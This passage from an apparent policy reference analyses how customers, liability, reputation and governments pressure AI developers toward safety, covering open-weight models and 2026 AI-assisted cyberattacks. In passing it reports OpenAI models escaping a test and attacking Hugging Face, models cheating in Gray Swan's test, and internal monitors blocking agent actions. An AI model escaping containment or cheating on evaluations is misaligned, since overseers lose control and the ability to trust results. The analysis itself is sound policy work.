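The developer may invest too little because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it bargains for half of each customer's gain, charges a flat subscription, and has to quadruple its investment to double its value to customers. As long as customers still add work of their own, the developer would invest only a quarter of what is best for the industry. Tsoy finds that it invests even less if it charges by usage.

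The developer's customers would gladly pay for more safety work if they could agree to do so together. But each negotiates alone, and its rivals would also benefit from any improvement it paid for. Banks and other large buyers therefore have good reason to make joint demands of their AI suppliers.

The main version of the theory includes only one AI developer. Tsoy argues that adding competitors would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, if switching is costly for customers.

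### What audits, fines and liability would change

Suppose auditors could perfectly enforce a minimum level of safety investment by the developer. In the earlier example, each customer wants a total of 100 units, and the developer provides 60. If a rule raised the developer's contribution to 80, each customer would cut its own from 40 to 20, and the total would stay at 100. The industry would save money because the developer would do once what many customers had each been doing separately, but accidents would not fall. They would fall only if the rule required more than 100 units.

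If a voluntary standard only requires developers to do work that their customers would otherwise do, it could therefore make little difference even when many developers follow it. A very strict rule, however, could make an AI model unprofitable and drive its developer out of the market. Enforcement would also be much weaker in practice than Tsoy assumes, since the voluntary standards carry no fines.

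Fines for accidents work by raising b. If β is 1, a fine that quadrupled b would double the customers' target and halve the rate of avoidable accidents. The fine would also reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI.

Tsoy then makes the developer liable for accidents. If the law only moves an existing cost from customers to the developer, safety investment does not change, because the developer raises its fees to cover the risk. If the law adds a cost that neither side paid before, safety investment usually rises. The exception is when safety work can prevent little of the new cost, because liability then mainly shrinks the business, which leaves the developer less reason to invest in safety.

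The first result depends on the two sides negotiating fees and safety work together. A large bank might do that, but a small firm on standard terms cannot. Even so, the result suggests that an indemnity, which moves a customer's losses to the developer, does little for outsiders. To protect them, the law would have to make somebody in the deal pay for losses that outsiders now bear.

Tsoy's theory covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more safety training. It excludes catastrophic risk, and it assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use and that the AI model does not let one customer drive the others out of business. These assumptions suit a travel agency's chatbot much better than an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The results are purely theoretical, so they are more useful for predicting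 the direction of an effect than its size.

### When customers bear only part of the harm

Tsoy considers harm to consumers in an appendix, but only to ask how much safety would be best for society. The companies still ignore any harm that costs them nothing. This reference's own extension, below, estimates how much difference that makes.

Suppose customers bear only a share s of the total harm from accidents. (This is a different quantity from the s in the rough test, which was a share of the developer's business.) If b now stands for all the harm, customers act as though it were s × b, and their target becomes:

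k = (β × s × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

If β is 1, investment is proportional to the square root of s. For example, if an accident costs the customer $4 and other people $96, s is 0.04. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so customers want only 20% of the safety work they would want if they bore all the harm, which makes the avoidable accident rate five times as high.

| Share of harm that customers bear | Safety investment, compared with counting all harm | Avoidable accident rate |
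|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 times |
| 25% | 50% | 2 times |
| 4% | 20% | 5 times |
| 1% | 10% | 10 times |

Customers who bear 4% of the harm still support 20% of the investment. This is because the first safety measures prevent the most accidents, so they are worth buying even for a small share of the benefit.

The numbers depend heavily on β. If β is 0.3, which is closer to the exponents in published scaling laws for language models, investment falls to about 8% but the accident rate only doubles. The fivefold figure applies only where the customers' target determines the total. If the developer invests so much that customers add nothing, its investment still falls, because its fees reflect only the customers' losses. With the developer example's assumptions and a β of 1, the total falls to about 34% and accidents roughly triple.

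The extension also leaves out an effect that Tsoy includes. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them, and the extra sales cause some accidents. Counting all the harm therefore does not always justify more safety work, although it should when most of the harm is preventable.

A more serious limitation is that the extension assumes the same work protects customers and outsiders equally well. Tsoy shows that if different kinds of safety need different work, companies choose how much to invest in each separately. An agent's accuracy with refunds would then have an s close to 1, since the retailer bears most of the loss. A safeguard against helping terrorists would have an s close to zero, and customers would pay for almost none of it, so a developer could respond perfectly to its customers and still neglect that kind of safety.

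### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Attackers began using AI agents much more widely in the autumn of 2026, and officials in Britain, Japan and the United States reported a surge in attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen the rise since September. Attackers were using software that security teams had built to test their own defences, and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Artex, the most prominent of these tools, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

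Japan has the most detailed figures, in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table of recent data breaches. The commission received 166 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day). The number of people affected between April and mid-October adds up to about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because the total counts some people more than once.

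The Japanese table does not show how many of the attackers used AI. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), many did, but other causes may explain part of the rise. The figures are also provisional. They may count a breach twice if both a company and its contractor reported it, but they leave out most financial and telecommunications firms. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) lists a life insurer, a discount retailer, an airline and a university hospital among the organisations that announced possible leaks in the last week of October.

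On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

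Most of the victims probably had no contract with the developer of the AI model that the attackers used, although the officials did not describe the victims' contracts. Some of the organisations surely buy AI services, perhaps even from the same developer. But a traveller whose records leaked from an airline cannot penalise the developer, and the airline cannot put commercial pressure on a developer it doesn't buy from.

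In the extension, s is close to zero for this kind of harm. The developer's law-abiding customers lose nothing when someone else uses its model in an attack. Attackers gain from the harm and would prefer weaker safeguards, so their demand gives the developer a reason to weaken them.

Others besides developers could have prevented the damage. The NCSC said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. It may often be cheaper for an airline to secure its systems than for a developer to stop every misuse of a model. But the airline's passengers, who could do neither, bore part of the loss.

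### What liability law can add

The most obvious remedy is to let outsiders sue. Trout argues that liability matters more for accidents that hurt third parties than for those that hurt a product's customers. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the market already provides some of the deterrence that the law is meant to provide. Bystanders do not pay for the product, so their losses cannot lower its price.

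In the extension, even partial liability makes a large difference. Suppose again that each accident costs the customer $4 and outsiders $96. If courts made the developer pay half of the outsiders' losses, the companies in the deal would bear $52 of every $100 of harm. Safety investment would rise from 20% to about 72% of the full level, and the accident rate would fall from five times to about 1.4 times the rate at full investment. If the developer paid only a tenth of the outsiders' losses, investment would reach about 37% of the full level, and the accident rate would be about 2.7 times the rate at full investment.

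Some of this liability already exists. Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that companies have a general legal duty to take reasonable care, and that people are already suing AI developers over chatbots they say contributed to self-harm. But those cases mainly concern a chatbot's own users. The class action over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a closer example of harm to outsiders, and that harm is unusually easy to trace because the models escaped from OpenAI's own test.

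Hadfield and Freedman argue that private oversight depends on liability, because without liability insurers cannot price AI risk and an auditor's bad findings have no consequences. They favour an Ohio bill under which, if a licensed organisation had verified a developer's safety, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of verification. The bill would give developers a good reason to accept outside checks, but it would also make lawsuits harder for victims to win. If the verifiers were lenient, the bill could reduce the pressure that liability puts on developers.

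Liability is weak against most of the autumn's attacks because victims would struggle to prove whose AI model was involved. The FBI warned that attackers can fake the text that identifies their software, and that an internet address linked to an attack may later belong to someone innocent. It named no attackers, and Skinner reports that it announced no charges. Even if the police caught an attacker, a victim would still have to identify the model and prove in court that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. The developer could blame the criminal, or cite the NCSC's view that ordinary security would have stopped nearly all such attacks.

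Liability also weakens when a developer is judgment-proof, because victims cannot recover more than it has. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of Texas oil and gas producers as evidence that limited assets affect behaviour. When Texas required producers to put up financial guarantees, some small producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and environmental outcomes improved.

The owners of a company facing bankruptcy could lose its future profits as well as its assets, so the company may be more careful than its assets alone would suggest. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this possible loss makes a firm more careful if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but leads it to cut safety spending if the main threat is weak profits. An AI start-up that must release a better model soon or run out of money fits the second case, so the threat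 of a lawsuit years later may have little effect on it.

### Reputation and customers who are also victims

A company can lose business for harming outsiders even when nobody sues. Card processors pushed Civitai to delete AI models of real people, although those people were not the processors' customers. Businesses may also avoid a notorious supplier because they don't want to appear in news stories about it.

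Reputational pressure works only if people know whom to blame. In Martin's account of the British warning, the NCSC named Artex and five other attack tools, but not the AI models that attackers used with them. A developer whose model was inside one of those tools would have suffered little reputational damage. Reputation also does less to keep firms careful when they have more competitors or sell more similar products, according to research on ordinary products that Trout summarises.

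Customers can also be victims of AI misuse. An insurer that buys AI services and loses its clients' records in an AI-assisted attack has a direct interest in making AI models harder to misuse. Many companies are in this position, and together they might have considerable influence over developers.

A customer gains little by acting alone against harm from other people's use of a model. Suppose an insurer pays a developer $5 million a year and learns that attackers are using the same developer's model. If the insurer cancels its contract, it loses a useful product, but the attackers can still use the model and the insurer is almost as likely to be attacked as before. If the attackers use an open model that the insurer has never bought, it has no contract to cancel. By contrast, a travel agency that switches to a more accurate chatbot gets the full benefit of the change.

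### Depositors and taxpayers

A bank's depositors are like an AI developer's customers in that they have a contract with the company, and those with uninsured money have a strong reason to leave if the bank looks weak. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that served many technology companies. Regulators closed it the next day. Depositors who left early protected themselves, but their withdrawals did not make the bank safer for those who remained.

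Taxpayers are more like the outsiders, because they may have to pay for a rescue but have no deposit to withdraw from the bank that needs it. Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail and often do not charge it for the protection. Banks can then keep the profits from risky decisions while taxpayers bear some of the losses, much as an AI developer can profit from a model whose misuse harms strangers.

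Taxpayers at least have a government that can act for them before anything goes wrong. Bank supervisors enforce capital rules and can inspect a bank that its depositors still trust. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators also made the largest banks issue debt that the authorities can write off or convert into shares if a bank fails. In 2023 the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, then charged other banks for the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits.

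The EU's AI Act partly protects outsiders through its rules on systemic risk. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House Accord gives anyone the power to act on the public's behalf or requires developers to set money aside for the people they might harm.

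## Which developers commercial pressure barely reaches

Customers who want to protect outsiders can pressure a developer only if it needs their business. The same is true of lenders, cloud providers and app stores, and some developers need very little from any of them.

### What six developers need from others

Rolfes estimated the revenue figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in June 2026 by scaling recent sales up to a full year. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, makes the open-weight Kimi models.

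| Developer | Customers | Capital | Computing power | Insurance | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mainly advertisers; its parent took in over $400 billion in 2025 | Mainly its own profits | Own data centres and its own chip designs | Captive insurer | Search, Android and its own cloud |
| Meta | Almost entirely advertisers; about $200 billion in 2025 | Mainly its own profits | Mainly its own data centres | Captive insurer | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
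| xAI | About $3.2 billion a year | Its parent, SpaceX | Own data centres, with capacity to rent out | Not public | X and the phone app stores |
| OpenAI | 50% to 60% consumers; $25 billion to $33 billion a year | Outside investors | Mostly rented | Up to $300 million, as reported in 2025 | ChatGPT, app stores and cloud catalogues |
| Anthropic | 80% businesses; $47 billion a year | Outside investors, including the public since November | Mostly rented, partly from SpaceX | Too little to cover its $1.5 billion settlement | Direct sales and cloud catalogues |
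| Moonshot AI | Some pay for its online service; many others pay nothing | Investors including Alibaba | Not public | Not public | Its own service and free downloads |

Anthropic is probably the most exposed of the six to commercial pressure. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Rolfes estimates that moving elsewhere in a hurry would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. This gives SpaceX real power over Anthropic, but SpaceX seems unlikely to use it to enforce safety standards because it also owns xAI, whose Grok 4.7 did far worse than Anthropic's models in Gray Swan's cheating test.

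A developer that needs little from outsiders may still be careful. Google can ignore most outsiders, yet it received the same grade as OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, while Meta and xAI did worse. The index graded six companies, which is too few to show whether commercial pressure explains any of these grades.

### Profits from another business

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income. In February 2026 Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. A week earlier, Meta had forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. Both companies also borrow, but their lenders expect to be repaid from advertising income, so an unsafe model would hardly worry the lenders.

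Advertisers could object to an unsafe model, but each one matters little to the developer. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook over hate speech, but Facebook's revenue for that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier.

SpaceX similarly protects xAI from commercial pressure. If a quarter of xAI's customers left over safety, the loss would be about $800 million a year, while SpaceX collects $15 billion a year from Anthropic alone for computing power.

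A company with its own data centres doesn't have to worry that a cloud provider will refuse to serve it. It still needs chips, and even Google relies on outside manufacturers such as TSMC to make the ones it designs. These suppliers could refuse to serve a developer because of its safety record, but none is publicly known to have done so.

Founder control removes another source of pressure at Meta and SpaceX. It makes less difference at Anthropic, whose founders still have to keep their business customers.

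Liability could influence a company as rich as Google even if no customer objected, but it is a weaker threat to a start-up with few assets. Safe Superintelligence had no revenue in June 2026, by Rolfes's figures, though investors valued it at $32 billion. It has no customers to lose, so only its investors and suppliers could apply commercial pressure.

### State support

Leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Private investors would eventually want a return, but China's government wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and may be willing to keep paying for one. The committees argue for restrictions on Chinese AI, so they have reason to stress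 this support. It is also hard to tell which developers would fail without it.

A government that pays AI developers can also impose conditions on them. Since 2023 China has required many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, though much of this process concerns political content. Foreign customers have little influence over the conditions.

Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, shows how little pressure may remain. It made the Seoul commitments in 2024. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which generally prevents American companies from supplying it without a licence. Zhipu has since released the weights of GLM-5.3. The House report says that the US standards agency, NIST, considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars'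 worth of computing.

This does not prove that Zhipu broke the commitments, because Zhipu sets its own thresholds. But American suppliers could hardly threaten to stop supplying Zhipu over a breach, since the US government had already made most of them stop for other reasons.

### Why open weights leave little to withdraw

If a company downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on its own computers, Moonshot receives no payment and may not know that the company uses the model. If the company later deletes the files because it thinks Moonshot is careless, Moonshot loses no revenue.

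In the rough test, V is close to zero for users like this. The chance of detection, p, may be fairly high, because anyone can test the files for as long as they like. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how an open-weight model behaves than about how a closed one does, but they have less power to act on what they find.

Closed models are much easier to withdraw than open-weight ones. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 took them offline worldwide for 18 days. No government or customer could withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

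This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days back to when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be larger.

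Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026. Its October post *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public tests.

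Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, which limits what pressure on closed developers can achieve. If customers persuaded Anthropic to delay a model until it had better safeguards against cyberattacks, an open-weight developer might release a similar model soon afterwards, and users could remove any safeguards it had.

The delay might still slow the open-weight developer too. The House report finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract them by distillation, training one model on another's outputs. If this is right, a developer that keeps a dangerous model off the market also keeps its rivals from copying it.

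The House report also describes an attack that the victims could not have stopped by cancelling a contract. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports said the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### What open-weight developers still need

Few open-weight developers give everything away. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its paid service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the service charged $2 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The House report says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. As these developers earn more from customers, they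 will have more revenue to lose if those customers leave.

Releasing a model for free gives the most protection from commercial pressure to a developer that has little other business. Amazon also releases open weights, but businesses pay it large sums for cloud computing. A bank that objected to how Amazon tested Ergo could raise the matter when its cloud contract came up for renewal.

Most of the companies best placed to refuse open-weight models want more of them. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, GitHub and Hugging Face, asked American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that open models make users less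 dependent on one supplier and help defenders prepare for AI-assisted attacks. These benefits are real and give a cautious business good reasons to choose an open-weight model.

### Why American companies choose Chinese models

The House committees looked at three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees found that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies adopt these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They also found that much of this use is hard to track, since a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

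Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports the point about price and quality. In September, it reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on one index and cost 60% as much. Two committee chairmen reached much the same conclusion, though Mozilla favours open models and they want fewer companies to use the Chinese ones.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". His warning is fair for risks that fall mainly on other people, but it is too sweeping overall because buyers do act when a supplier threatens their own data.

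The committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Contractors would probably respond quickly, as many did when the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers see which models they are using.

The proposed bar depends on where a model comes from, so it would do little to enforce a safety standard. Moonshot would still be barred if it published better tests or hired an auditor, so it would have no new reason to do either. Senator Tom Cotton has called for a similar ban, arguing that audits of open weights give "limited assurances", according to Semafor. He may be right about hidden backdoors, but a rule that let developers qualify by passing an audit would at least reward the careful ones.

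### Models that never go on sale

A developer can also use a model to speed up its own research without selling the model. Customers then cannot refuse to buy it, and cloud catalogues and app stores cannot drop it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)). In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

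Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. Because Anthropic's own model did the rating, the direction of change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

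The same article gives some idea of the risks. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000 or more. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sent about 50 to human reviewers. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, but customers know about them only because Anthropic published the figures.

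Internal use also makes it easier to keep a promise to withhold a dangerous model, because a developer that keeps the model off the market loses sales but can still use it to build the next one. Outsiders may then credit the developer with restraint, even though the model could still escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or help design a successor with the same faults.

Most developers still face some commercial pressure, because they eventually need revenue or new investment to pay for computing. But investors may welcome faster research, so they are more likely to encourage internal use of AI than to restrict it. Better figures on internal use could help the few investors who object to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that embedded evaluators monitor these figures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal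 would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make such disclosure compulsory.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A government could reach a developer that has no foreign customers by putting pressure on the country where it works. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization to do this. It would work in four steps:

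1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards, and each writes them into its own law.
2. The organisation checks whether each country enforces the standards, and certifies the country if it does.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.
4. A country may have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate.

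Sanctions are often weak because each country would rather leave the costly part to others. To address this, the last step is a rule under which a country that failed to enforce the bans could lose its own access to the certified markets.

Suppose an uncertified country exports $50 billion of cars and electronics a year to certified countries, and its best AI developer gives away its models. The developer has no foreign sales to lose, but carmakers that use its models do, so they would have good reason to press their government to regulate the developer. Unlike customers, the government could inspect a model before anyone downloads the weights and examine models that the developer uses only internally.

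The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, whose lists have had large effects on smaller economies. The United States and China are much harder to exclude, and together they produce most frontier models. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a car's designers had used an uncertified model, particularly a renamed one. A ban on the AI services themselves would be easier to enforce, but people could still use downloaded weights.

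This is also a plan for new law, so it would need the government agreement that voluntary standards are supposed to do without. Its contribution to market discipline is the idea of making market access depend on safety.

### Pressure through the firms that use a model

Countries without frontier developers still have some influence over AI, because companies there use it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call these countries "deployer states" in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*. A Brazilian regulator might struggle to fine an American or Chinese developer, but it can fine a Brazilian bank that uses the developer's model. The bank then has a reason to demand evidence from the developer or choose another model.

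Hacker and colleagues think regulators can handle these firms more easily than big developers because the firms are numerous and each has little market power. This helps regulators resist lobbying, but it also gives them more companies to inspect. Requiring firms to use only models with a recognised test report would avoid much of that inspection.

Hacker and colleagues accept that rules for local firms cannot deal with every risk, and that foreign developers are much harder to regulate. They suggest that deployer states form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each country usually has one vote. The standards could influence developers that want to sell in large markets such as the EU, where following a recognised standard can count as evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

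Pressing businesses to use only approved models may be the best available way to influence open-weight developers, since a bank has customers, insurers and a licence to lose even if the developer does not. A developer might also care about losing users who pay it nothing. For example, a government that supports open-weight models to gain international influence loses some of that influence when foreign banks and hospitals stop using them. But criminals would ignore any rule about approved models.

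### When customers move to less careful developers

Pressure on developers that follow a standard can also drive business to developers that don't. If compliance raises the price of a developer's models or delays their release, some customers will switch.

Suppose careful developers have a share m of all AI use and cause r accidents per million uses. A stricter standard lowers their rate to r′, while careless developers continue to cause n. The standard reduces total accidents only if the share of all use that moves to careless developers stays below:

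d = m × (r − r′) ÷ (n − r′)

Suppose careful developers have 80% of the market, the standard cuts their accident rate from 1 to 0.5, and the careless rate is 5. Then d is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 9%. If more than 9% of all use moved from careful to careless developers, the standard would cause more accidents than it prevented. The calculation assumes that total use stays the same and that all accidents are equally bad.

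Customers can switch models quickly. Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). The rise suggests that many customers would leave if a standard made closed models much more expensive. It is not evidence that safety standards drove customers away, because price and quality probably explain most of it.

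Buyers have less reason to switch to a cheaper developer when a safety measure also benefits them. Four open-weight models cheated far more often than Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's test, so a company that switches to save money may get a less reliable agent. A safeguard against biological weapons gives most buyers no such benefit. If it raises the price, they have a reason to leave, and only a rule that also covers the cheaper developer or its users would remove that reason.
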